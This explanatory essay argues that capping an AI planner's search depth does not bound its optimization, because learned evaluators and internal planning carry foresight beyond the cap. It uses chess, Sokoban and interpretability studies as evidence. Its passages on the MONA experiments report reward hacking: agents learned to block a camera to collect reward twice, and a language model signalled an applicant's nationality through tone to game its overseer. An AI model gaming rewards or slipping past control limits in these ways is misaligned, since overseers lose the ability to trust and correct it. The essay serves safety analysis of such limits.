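# Why capping an explicit planner's depth does not bound an agent's optimization

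## Planning depth, horizon and optimization

Planning means choosing an action by working out what would follow from it. Some AI agents do this with an explicit planner, a hand-written search procedure that expands possible future actions and compares where they lead. The planner's search depth is the number of steps ahead that it expands, and a depth cap is a safety limit on that number. The cap is meant to prevent an agent from pursuing long-term schemes by stopping it from looking far ahead. But modern planners call trained neural networks as they search, and those networks can make the agent's choice depend on outcomes beyond the steps searched. How much the cap limits the agent therefore depends on what the networks have learned.

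People want to cap planning depth because they worry about agents that plan over long periods. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that these agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. They proposed forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, because testing is unlikely to uncover the tendency in them. A depth cap looks like a milder remedy because developers could keep the agent and restrict how far ahead it plans.

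### A game with ten matches

A small game illustrates most of the terms used here. Two players start with ten matches and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last match wins. The *state* is the number of matches left and whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move. The *reward* is a number that scores what has just happened. The player who takes the last match gets +1, the other gets −1, and both get 0 on every earlier move. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One poor policy is "always take one".

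The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards: a reward that arrives k moves late counts for only γᵏ of its face value. The *value function* gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that a player can expect from there on under a given policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a win on the fifth move from now is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Arthur Samuel needed something like a discount for his checkers program, which learned from experience and which he described in the *IBM Journal* in 1959. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play led to a win, so the scores did not separate the direct route from the ones that wasted time. Samuel took a little off the score for each move of delay, and the program began to play more directly for the win.

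In the match game, a player who faces a multiple of four loses to perfect play, because the opponent can always reply so that the two moves together remove four matches. The winning move from ten is therefore to take two and leave eight, and the win comes four moves later.

### Searching to a fixed depth

A planner that does not know this pattern has to search for it. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described the basic method. The planner lists its possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth, producing a tree of positions. It scores the positions at the ends of the tree with an evaluation function. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring reply and that it will choose the highest-scoring move itself. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to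 each. Black's best replies give White scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1.

Where chance takes the place of an opponent, the same backward calculation reads:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, s′) + γVₙ(s′)]

Here P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over the possible next states, and n is the number of search steps left. The calculation ends at V₀, the number the planner assigns to a state where it stops searching.

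A chess program can't search every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that a full search from the opening position would cover about 10¹²⁰ lines. He sketched an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stops. It added up the pieces, with nine for a queen and five for a rook, and made small adjustments for pawn structure and mobility. Such a score can be badly wrong if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. For example, if it stops just after White has captured a queen, White seems to be winning, even though Black is about to take a queen back.

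The match game shows how much the effect of a depth cap depends on V₀. Suppose the planner looks three moves ahead and scores every unfinished game as zero. Three moves remove at most nine matches, so no line reaches the end. Every line therefore scores zero, and the three opening moves tie. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) specifies a learning agent that plans this way, looking n steps ahead and setting V₀ to zero. In that design no reward past step n can affect the choice, so capping the depth also caps how far ahead the agent's concerns reach.

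If the planner instead uses an exact evaluator, which scores a position as lost for the player to move whenever the number of matches is a multiple of four, a cap of one move is enough to find the winning move. The planner evaluates nine, eight and seven matches, finds that eight is lost for the opponent, and takes two. Shannon made the same observation about Nim, the older game with several piles, where a short binary calculation distinguishes won positions from lost ones. A machine that looks one move ahead and applies this calculation plays perfectly, and one such machine already existed when he wrote.

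Few problems have an exact rule of this kind, so developers train a neural network to approximate one. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, applies a simple non-linear operation and passes the result to the next layer. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. In a language model, each pass yields one token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs do well by some measure. A *learned evaluator* is a network that takes in a state and estimates its long-run value. A *policy network* takes in a situation and outputs action probabilities directly. Running either network does not increase the planner's depth count.

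### Four quantities under one name

"Bounded planning" can mean limiting how many steps the planner expands, how far ahead the outcomes that matter lie, how much computation is spent, or how strongly the result is selected. Ordinary usage tends to merge the first two. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* defines the planning horizon as how far the agent looks into the future when deciding what to do, and calls an agent that looks one step ahead greedy or myopic. By that definition the Nim machine is myopic, even though it never loses from a winning position. It is clearer to use *search depth* for the number of steps expanded and *horizon* for how far into the future the outcomes that affect the choice lie, regardless of which computation accounts for them.

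The horizon used in training is also separate from planning depth. In myopic training, as *MONA* (2025) defines it, the agent learns only from the reward for its next action, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. This restricts what training reinforces but does not limit any planner's depth. It also does not have to produce a short-sighted agent. *MONA* adds an overseer's approval to the reward, and the overseer may approve an action because of where it is likely to lead. The agent then maximizes a one-step score that already includes a judgement about the long run, much as the one-move planner does with its exact evaluator. In *MONA*, however, the foresight comes from a person's judgement and never from real-world outcomes, and the safety case depends on that.

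The amount of computation varies even at a fixed depth. A chess player has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, while a forced sequence of captures gives a handful. Standard pruning methods choose the same move as a full search to the same depth, but examine far fewer positions. Computation is also hard to count when an agent reuses earlier work. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that it is often unclear what a single run consists of, since an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another.

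Strength of selection is the hardest of the four to define precisely. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed measuring it by the share p of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. This share is also the chance that a randomly picked outcome would be at least as good. The optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits. If p is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, and each further bit halves p.

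A planner that draws 16 options at random and keeps the one it scores highest will typically end up with one around the top sixteenth of all options, which is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of optimization. A policy network that does no search could be trained to give probability 1/2 to an excellent option that a random chooser would pick once in 1,000 tries. A single sample from this network is 500 times as likely as a random pick to be that option, which is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

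The 9 bits compare two probabilities, whereas Yudkowsky's formula measures the outcome. It gives log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits, when the excellent option comes up and nothing else is as good. Both calculations need a baseline for what would happen without optimization, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several measures using such a default distribution. Whichever formula is used, drawing 16 options can raise the probability of any given option at most sixteenfold, which is again 4 bits. A random search would need about 693 draws for an even chance of finding the excellent option.

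One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure ignores the number of trials. That is useful here, because it separates the strength of the result from the effort behind it. A more serious objection is that the network's 9 bits belong to training, which selected the answer that the network only repeats. Yudkowsky allows for both ways of counting. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, did their optimizing once, while the machine had to optimize anew in each game. The choice between these accounts matters for explaining where a capability came from, but it matters less for a safety limit applied when the system is used, since the action taken is equally selected either way. The measure's practical weakness is that it needs a full preference ordering and a baseline, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can compute it exactly for most real problems.

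In the match game, one of the three opening moves wins, so finding it counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of optimization.

| Way of choosing the first move | Steps expanded | Horizon | Future positions examined | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, cap of 3, unfinished games score zero | 3 | 3 moves | 39 | none (all moves tie) |
| Search, cap of 5, unfinished games score zero | 5 | 5 moves | 262 | 1.6 bits |
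| Search, cap of 1, exact evaluator | 1 | end of the game | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Memorized rule: "leave a multiple of four" | 0 | end of the game | 0 | 1.6 bits |

In the table, the planner with the tightest working cap looks further ahead than the one with a cap of three, and uses less computation. The memorized rule, a policy with no planner, does as well as any of the planners.

### Why a depth cap appeals

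A depth cap is one number in a program. Developers can set it before the agent runs, and inspectors can read it in the code and use a log to confirm that the planner stayed within it. They can do this without understanding the agent's goals or the inside of its networks.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the most explicit safety case for such a limit. It defines an agent that acts indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead, and it credits the design with three advantages. The agent will not invest in new capabilities that become useful only after N steps, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. Mistakes in the reward function about the far future have no immediate safety consequences. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short sight. All three advantages depend on the calculation excluding everything past step N. With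 the exact evaluator, the one-move planner in the match game does invest in a gain beyond its cap, leaving eight matches now and winning four moves later.

Limiting planning depth also has a mathematical appeal. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general procedure can certify an open-ended, self-modifying system as safe, and lists bounded-horizon planning as one way to get a system that can be checked. Limiting optimization to k future steps makes the decision tree decidable, meaning that a procedure can settle questions about it in finite time, but the planner then can't take long-term consequences into account. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, finds a similar tradeoff in the planning limits that developers use in practice, such as budgets on tool calls or cost, which typically give up autonomy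 and optimality for predictability.

Other designs limit quantities other than planning depth. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats limits on the amount of optimization separately from limits on the planning horizon. One way to limit optimization that it discusses is the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among the top-ranked fraction of actions. A quantilizer restricted to the best sixteenth applies at most 4 bits of optimization relative to the pool it draws from, however those actions were ranked. Unlike a depth cap, this bounds selection directly. DeepMind nonetheless expects such designs to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. Osogami would limit the number of consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement. Like a depth cap, this limit has the advantage of being observable, but it counts actions the agent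 carries out rather than actions it considers in advance.

### The argument against relying on the cap

The case that a depth cap fails by itself can be set out in five steps.

1. The cap counts only the steps that the explicit planner expands.
2. The planner calls learned networks, to score the states where it stops, to propose actions, or both.
3. Those networks can carry information about consequences that lie beyond the cap.
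4. Training can also produce planning inside the networks, which the cap does not count.
5. So the cap alone does not bound the agent's optimization, whether that means how far ahead the outcomes lie that shape its choices or how strongly those choices are selected.

Steps 1 and 2 are facts about a design, and anyone with the code can check them. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), for example, documents its system's limits carefully. Its planner searches breadth-first from the current state, expands at most B states, and reports that it hit its limit if it has found no plan by then. The system can also make at most 3 + 2N language model calls per turn, where N is the maximum number of execution decisions. Both limits are exact, but they don't describe what the language model computes during a call.

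The match game already shows that step 3 is possible, but a person wrote its evaluator. Samuel's checkers program acquired the same kind of foresight from play. In the simplest version, the program always searched three moves ahead, and it saved each position it met in a game with the score from that search. When a later search ended on a saved position, the program used the stored score, which already reflected three further moves. The result was in effect a six-move score. The program saved that too, and a later game could extend it to nine moves with the search still capped at three.

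Samuel stored search results in a table of positions. A network stores the results of many searches or games less exactly, by compressing them into weights that also give answers for positions it wasn't trained on. Storing the results of long searches so that they don't have to be repeated at the time of use is called *amortization*. Osogami describes how an agent might do this continually. A slow, deliberate process works out a plan, and developers or the agent itself retrain a fast, intuitive process to carry out similar tasks. The slow process can then make plans that build on those tasks without working them out again.

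Step 4 is a bolder claim and needs evidence from inside trained networks. A forward pass may do more than look up stored estimates. A language model is trained to predict one token at a time, but it may predict the next word better if it has already worked out where the sentence is heading. A network that forms a course of future actions and uses it to choose the present one is doing *internal planning*. If it searches over options using an objective of its own, it is what the safety literature calls a mesa-optimizer. The conclusion in step 5 does not depend on step 4, because step 3 is enough to reach it. But internal planning would make the gap harder to assess, because stored estimates are likely to be least reliable in situations unlike those in training, while a network that plans could work out something new.

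The cap still affects play. When the match-game planner scored positions at its stopping point as zero, a cap of three left it unable to distinguish winning moves from losing ones. Explicit search also catches errors that even a good evaluator makes, such as missing that a queen is about to be recaptured, so less search usually means weaker play. In error bounds for limited search, the size of that loss depends on how wrong the evaluator can be. The loss shrinks as the evaluator improves, and with the exact rule for the match game, even a cap of one causes no loss.

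## How a learned evaluator carries the future past the depth cap

In the match game, a one-move planner could play perfectly because a person supplied the exact rule. A trained network supplies only estimates, so the third step of the argument depends on whether estimates can replace that rule and how much worse the planner performs when they are wrong. None of this requires the network itself to plan.

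### Why one step can be enough

The *optimal* value function, V*, gives the reward an agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from each state onward. This function satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, s′) + γV*(s′)]

In words, a state's value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, for the action that makes this sum largest. The planner does the same calculation when it works backward from the states where it stops. If it scores those states with V*, one step of search returns V* again, and so does every further step. Searches to depth 1 and depth 50 therefore compute the same values and choose the same action. That action is optimal over an unlimited horizon, because the sum for each action already includes all the discounted reward the agent can get by taking it and acting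 optimally afterward.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The right door gives nothing at first, but every later move gives a reward of 0.1, forever. With γ = 0.99, those later rewards are worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 once the agent is through the door, and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 when it chooses. A planner capped at one move that uses the exact value function compares 1 with 9.9 and chooses the right door, even though about 60% of that value comes after the first 50 rewards. A planner that assigns zero value to everything past its cap needs a cap of at least 12 moves to make the same choice.

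### What an imperfect evaluator costs

Now suppose the evaluator's estimate can be wrong by up to e in any state, and the planner searches to depth d. Each step of search multiplies the largest possible error by γ, because the estimate enters the sum with that factor, and neither averaging over outcomes nor taking the maximum can enlarge it. The planner's score for each of its immediate options is therefore wrong by at most γᵈe. In the worst case it overrates a bad action by that amount and underrates the best action by the same amount, so one choice costs at most 2γᵈe. The agent runs the same risk on its next move, discounted by γ, then on the one after, discounted by γ², and so on. Adding these up gives:

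loss ≤ 2γᵈe / (1 − γ)

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on control with learned value functions, states the one-step case, where d = 1.

With γ = 0.99, a planner that searches 50 steps loses at most 121e. Capping the search at one step with the same evaluator raises that bound to 198e. Reducing the evaluator's largest error by 39%, to 0.61e, brings the bound back to 121e, the same improvement as 49 extra levels of search would give, because 0.99⁴⁹ is about 0.61.

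How much more accurate an evaluator must be to make up for a shallower search depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a one-step evaluator would have to be about 175 times as accurate to match a 50-step search. With γ = 0.999, a 5% improvement in accuracy is enough. By this measure, a depth cap has the least effect on agents that give the most weight to the distant future, which are the ones people want to cap.

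However, the formula gives a worst case and does not predict how well an agent will do. The term e is the evaluator's largest error in any state, while training mostly reduces errors in the kinds of states the evaluator encounters. An evaluator can be very accurate on average and still have a large e because of a few unusual states.

The formula also assumes that the planner knows exactly what each action does. For planners that have to learn this too, *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a related bound with an extra term for errors in the learned model. If value estimates can range up to the largest possible return, the model-error term, as written in *TD-M(PC)²*, is the same size at every depth, so deeper search reduces only the part of the loss that comes from the evaluator.

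### How training extends the reach

A planner with a short search can train its own evaluator to account for rewards beyond the search's depth. In a corridor 12 steps long, for example, an agent can step forward or back and gets a reward of 1 only for stepping out of the far end. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the planner can search at most three moves ahead. At first the evaluator scores every square as zero. A search from the entrance finds no reward, so all the options tie.

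Now let the planner search from every square, train the evaluator on the results, and repeat. In the first round, only searches from the last three squares reach the reward. In the second round, a search that starts six steps from the reward stops at a square that already has a value, and passes that value back. Each round moves the frontier another three steps:

| Round | Squares that gain a value (steps from the reward) | Value of the farthest square |
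|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4 to 6 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 7 to 9 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 10 to 12 | 0.31 |

After four rounds, every square has its correct value, and the values rise towards the exit. Developers could now lower the cap to one move and the agent would still walk the whole corridor, even though no search ever looked more than three moves ahead. Samuel's checkers program increased its effective search depth in the same way, using a table of saved positions instead of a network.

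Repeating the backward calculation is called value iteration, and *MONA* points out that M steps of it amount to optimizing over a horizon of M steps. Four rounds of three steps therefore give a 12-step horizon. An inspector reading the code would have to multiply the search depth by the number of training rounds to find the horizon.

For a neural network, even that product is not a limit. A network that has learned that value rises towards the exit may give sensible scores to squares that no search has covered. Training can also spread value along the whole corridor in a single round, if the agent happens to reach the exit once and training uses that final result as the target for every square the agent visited.

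Developers use the same loop on a large scale and call it *expert iteration*. A search guided by the current network usually chooses better actions than the network alone, so it can act as the expert. The network learns to imitate the expert's choices, and the improved network then guides the next round. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

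*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, trains its network. The network starts with random weights and plays itself using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more deeply than others. One output learns to predict how the search distributed its choices among the possible moves, and another learns to predict the result of the game.

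The move output is a clear case of amortization, since it stores the conclusions of searches that each took hundreds of network evaluations. The result output carries information from further ahead, because it is trained to predict who won and so learns about the end of the game regardless of how deep any search went.

Monroe and colleagues also showed that the stored conclusions can pass from one network to another. Generating games takes by far the most computation in training, so they trained new networks on a fixed set of games from a 2024 training run. In early experiments, networks trained on games from an older type of network became practically as strong as those trained on games from the newer type. They concluded that the strength of the search-assisted teacher matters far more than the design of the network inside it.

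### Strong chess without search

Chess gives the clearest evidence of how much foresight a single evaluation can hold. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds assessing each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, each an estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. The computation would take a single processor about 8,864 days.

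They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these scores. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To play, the network scored each legal move and the program picked the move with the highest score, which amounts to planning with a depth cap of one move. Memorization cannot explain the results, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in training.

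In fast games against people on Lichess, the program reached an Elo rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. A 200-point lead in Elo means scoring about three quarters of the available points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players may not be comparable, and that the program's occasional tactical mistakes may do more damage against other programs than against people.

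The network also fell short of its teacher, which rated 2711 in the same tournament. Its input was only the current position, so it could not account for the rule that a position repeated three times is a draw. When it was winning easily, several moves could all score close to 100%, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish, a search engine, choose among the top five moves whenever all of them scored above 99%, so search helped finish some of the won games.

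Later networks are stronger. Monroe and colleagues trained a network with 191 million parameters that reached a rating of 2466 when it chose moves by scoring the position each possible move would lead to. The best network from 2024 stays at 2299 on the same scale. When the newer network chose a move directly, in one forward pass, it still reached 2374, using less than a fiftieth of the 2024 network's computation per move.

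Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained this network further with self-play that used no search. Training moved each position's value towards the estimate for the position one move later, as in the corridor with a cap of one. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the share of four-move checkmates found rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. The gains came from moves that the original network had ranked just below its first choice. Training did not recover any solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%, which suggests that this method mostly brought out what the network had already learned from earlier searches.

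Miłosz and colleagues also object to the label "grandmaster". Ratings from fast online games run well above those from formal play, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls needed to settle the claim. The exact label matters little to the argument about depth caps, because a program that looks one move ahead can still beat most people at a game where a move's consequences often appear much later. Some of these networks may also look ahead internally, but a good stored estimate would be enough to explain this kind of play.

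### What search still adds

Ruoss and colleagues compared two engines with and without search, using the same network each time:

| Engine | Cap of one move | With 400 search simulations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 440 |

An engine with an advantage of this size would score about 93% against its capped version. But the better evaluator made up for most of the lost search. With a cap of one, Leela came within 52 points of AlphaZero running its full search.

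The gain can be much larger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network was rated 1658 when it played its preferred move without search, and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. Part of that gap is probably because the version without search did not score the positions one move ahead. Returns diminished as search increased, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the first, reached 2873 with 100,000 searches per move, but the first network exceeded that rating with 10,000.

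A defender of depth caps can use these gains as an argument. When an unfamiliar situation misleads the evaluator, search can correct it by following a line of play until its consequences become clear. With search capped, the agent could pursue long plans only where training had already taught it which states are worth reaching. This limit would help safety if dangerous plans, such as ways to escape oversight, mostly depend on circumstances the agent hasn't met before.

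Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, give some idea of how large this effect could be. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best move, and had it play without search against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess it came third of the six players, 88 points above the average. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, it came fifth, 110 points below the average. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it played versions of a related engine that supports the variant, and came last, 350 points below the average.

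Against opponents on Lichess, however, the network was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffled start hurts both sides. A search engine plays both games the same way. This suggests that in new situations a capped agent would be at a disadvantage mainly against opponents that search, and less so against people who are equally unprepared. In Horde, the network did badly on Lichess too, with a rating of 1178.

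These results fit the objection, but they don't measure the effect of a depth cap. They compare a network with separate engines, and the weakened engines may play better or worse in some variants. A direct test would take one evaluator, vary the cap, and compare the loss in familiar and unfamiliar positions. The network also learned only which move to copy, whereas a planner needs an estimate of each position's value.

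Search can correct an evaluator's error only if the consequences appear within the steps it explores, or if it reaches states that the evaluator estimates more accurately. When every state within reach is equally unfamiliar to the evaluator, deeper search may return another bad estimate. A cap of 50 steps would leave much more room for correction than a cap of three, but would also allow much more explicit planning.

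More importantly, the objection shows that a cap can make an agent less competent in new situations, which is different from making it short-sighted. A wrong estimate of the distant future still affects what the agent does now. If an evaluator overrates states in which the agent has gathered resources, a one-step planner will move towards those states even where the resources turn out to be useless. The protection may also fade if the agent keeps training on its own experience, because new situations gradually become familiar.

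### Shortening the training horizon instead

A depth cap takes effect when the agent chooses an action. Developers can also shorten the horizon in the training objective, which changes what the evaluator learns to score highly.

One way is to lower the discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less but doesn't remove them. In the corridor, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the value at the entrance from 0.31 to about 0.0005. If a side door gave a reward of 0.001 and ended the game, the agent would now take it instead of walking to the exit. But without the side door, the agent would still walk all 12 steps, because even a tiny value is enough to break a tie.

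*MONA* describes a version of its method with a strict cutoff, in which rewards within M steps count and later ones have no direct influence. Suppose the corridor's evaluator learns only from rewards within three steps, and never from its own earlier estimates. Squares farther back then stay at zero, however long training lasts. A planner with a depth cap of three that uses this evaluator can account for rewards up to six steps away, so its options at the entrance tie again. With exact values, the total reach is the search depth plus the training horizon. Together, the two limits give the bound that people hope to get from the depth cap alone.

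*MONA* tested the effect of the training horizon in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, which has two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward for each box it pushes into the hole, but a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can collect the reward twice if it first blocks the camera with one box. Agents trained with a one-step horizon and accurate approval from an overseer put one box in the hole, as intended. Agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

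*MONA* also proves that one-step training gives the agent an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but no incentive to influence later states or rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to influence all of them. A depth cap does not change these incentives, because it does not change how the evaluator is trained.

The guarantee covers only what training rewards, though. An agent trained this way can still behave coherently over many steps, as language models do when they write whole paragraphs after learning to predict one token at a time. If the horizon is longer than one step, rewards past the cutoff can also influence the agent indirectly, because they shape its future actions, which affect the rewards it gets before the cutoff.

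The method also depends on where the overseer's approval comes from. In another *MONA* experiment, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. When approval depended on the decisions a frozen copy of the model later made, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. The cheating returned even though training was still one-step, because the approval now carried information about later outcomes.

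A practical overseer would probably be a learned model too. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with trained classifiers. In the original experiment's released data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the *MONA* agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the failures to too little optimization. Because the agent had barely learned the task, these results are weak evidence about whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

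The chess networks show that a short training objective does not limit an evaluator's horizon if the training data already contain information about later outcomes. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to predict one score at a time, with no discount factor or reward from later moves. It still learned to judge moves by how the game was likely to end, because the scores came from Stockfish's searches, which had already estimated this. To establish an evaluator's horizon, an inspector therefore needs to know how far into the future its training targets reach, as well as the discount factor and the cutoff in the training code.

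## Planning learned inside chess and Sokoban networks

Training can produce planning inside an agent's networks, and a cap on the explicit planner's depth does not limit that planning. Strong play alone can't show that a network plans, because good stored estimates could also explain it. Researchers have therefore examined the computation inside networks that play chess or solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

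### From heuristics to search

People use the word "planning" for several abilities. The table lists them from the least demanding to the most demanding:

| Claim | What the network does | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Responds to features of the present situation | Good play is enough |
| Look-ahead | Uses information about specific future actions or states | The information is present, and changing it changes the present choice |
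| Plan | Holds a course of future actions and acts on it | Editing the course makes the agent follow the edited version |
| Search | Produces several courses, evaluates them and picks one | Rival courses are present, along with a mechanism that rejects or selects them |

A network can use a heuristic without representing any future move. For example, it can recognize that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed. By contrast, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) defines a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) counts an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.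 A network that holds a plan and acts on it already does internal planning in the sense that matters for a depth cap, whether or not it also searches.

To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something, such as a future move, from the network's *activations* (the numbers its layers produce during a forward pass). If the probe succeeds, the information is probably present in the activations, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also have computed the answer itself. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw input, and compare the results.

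Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations during a forward pass and see how the output changes. They may set activations to zero (*ablation*) or replace them with activations from a different input (*activation patching*). Reading the algorithm from the weights is harder but can show more, because the weights are the same for every input, while an intervention only shows what happened on the inputs tested.

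### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and its Lichess rating is above 2600 when it chooses each move in one forward pass.

Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, components called *attention heads* copy information between squares. The network's final score for a move depends only on the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. So Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

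In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network uses look-ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on the activations at h4, whereas those activations should matter little if it merely recognizes that such knight moves tend to work.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on an altered version with one piece moved, added or removed. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered version. They chose alterations that strongly changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker version of the network, so that the test would target whatever the stronger network computes beyond simple patterns.

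The landing square of the follow-up, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The important information was on the altered piece's square in early layers, the follow-up's landing square in middle layers, and the landing square of the move to be played now in late layers. This is the order to expect if the network works out the follow-up before settling on the present move.

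Much of the connection between the two moves runs through one attention head, which Jenner and colleagues call L12H12, for the 12th head in the 12th layer. It often copies information from the follow-up move's landing square to the present move's landing square. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to the move's probability falling from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

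Other heads seem to compute the effects of the follow-up move. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 copy information along knight, bishop or rook moves. When the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads could calculate what the rook would attack from its new square. Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the follow-up's destination square, but only in the heads for the type of piece making that move. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

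Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the follow-up move, two turns ahead, from the network's activations. The probe was 92% accurate, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

The 92% accuracy applies to a selected set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that the weaker network could solve and those that Leela failed to solve, leaving 22,500. Such high accuracy was possible only because Leela had solved every remaining puzzle and each had a single best line. The selection also favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. Because of this selection, the result doesn't measure how often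 Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. Three different methods still gave matching results, and two of them changed the network's output, which shows that training can produce look-ahead.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested how far ahead the same network looks. Cruz found traces of the line up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves and starting with the one about to be played, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. The signal weakens with distance. Patching the landing square of the fifth move often had a noticeable effect, but probes for the seventh were only modestly better than probes on a random network.

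L12H12 also helps with these longer lines. It responds mainly to the pattern of landing squares, such as when a piece moves to a square and is captured there before the player strikes elsewhere. It responds to the same pattern whether the pattern starts with the present move or two turns later. This suggests that the network learned one mechanism and uses it at several distances, rather than memorizing separate rules for each. The mechanism isn't universal, since L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate and another head, L12H17, is more active in other positions.

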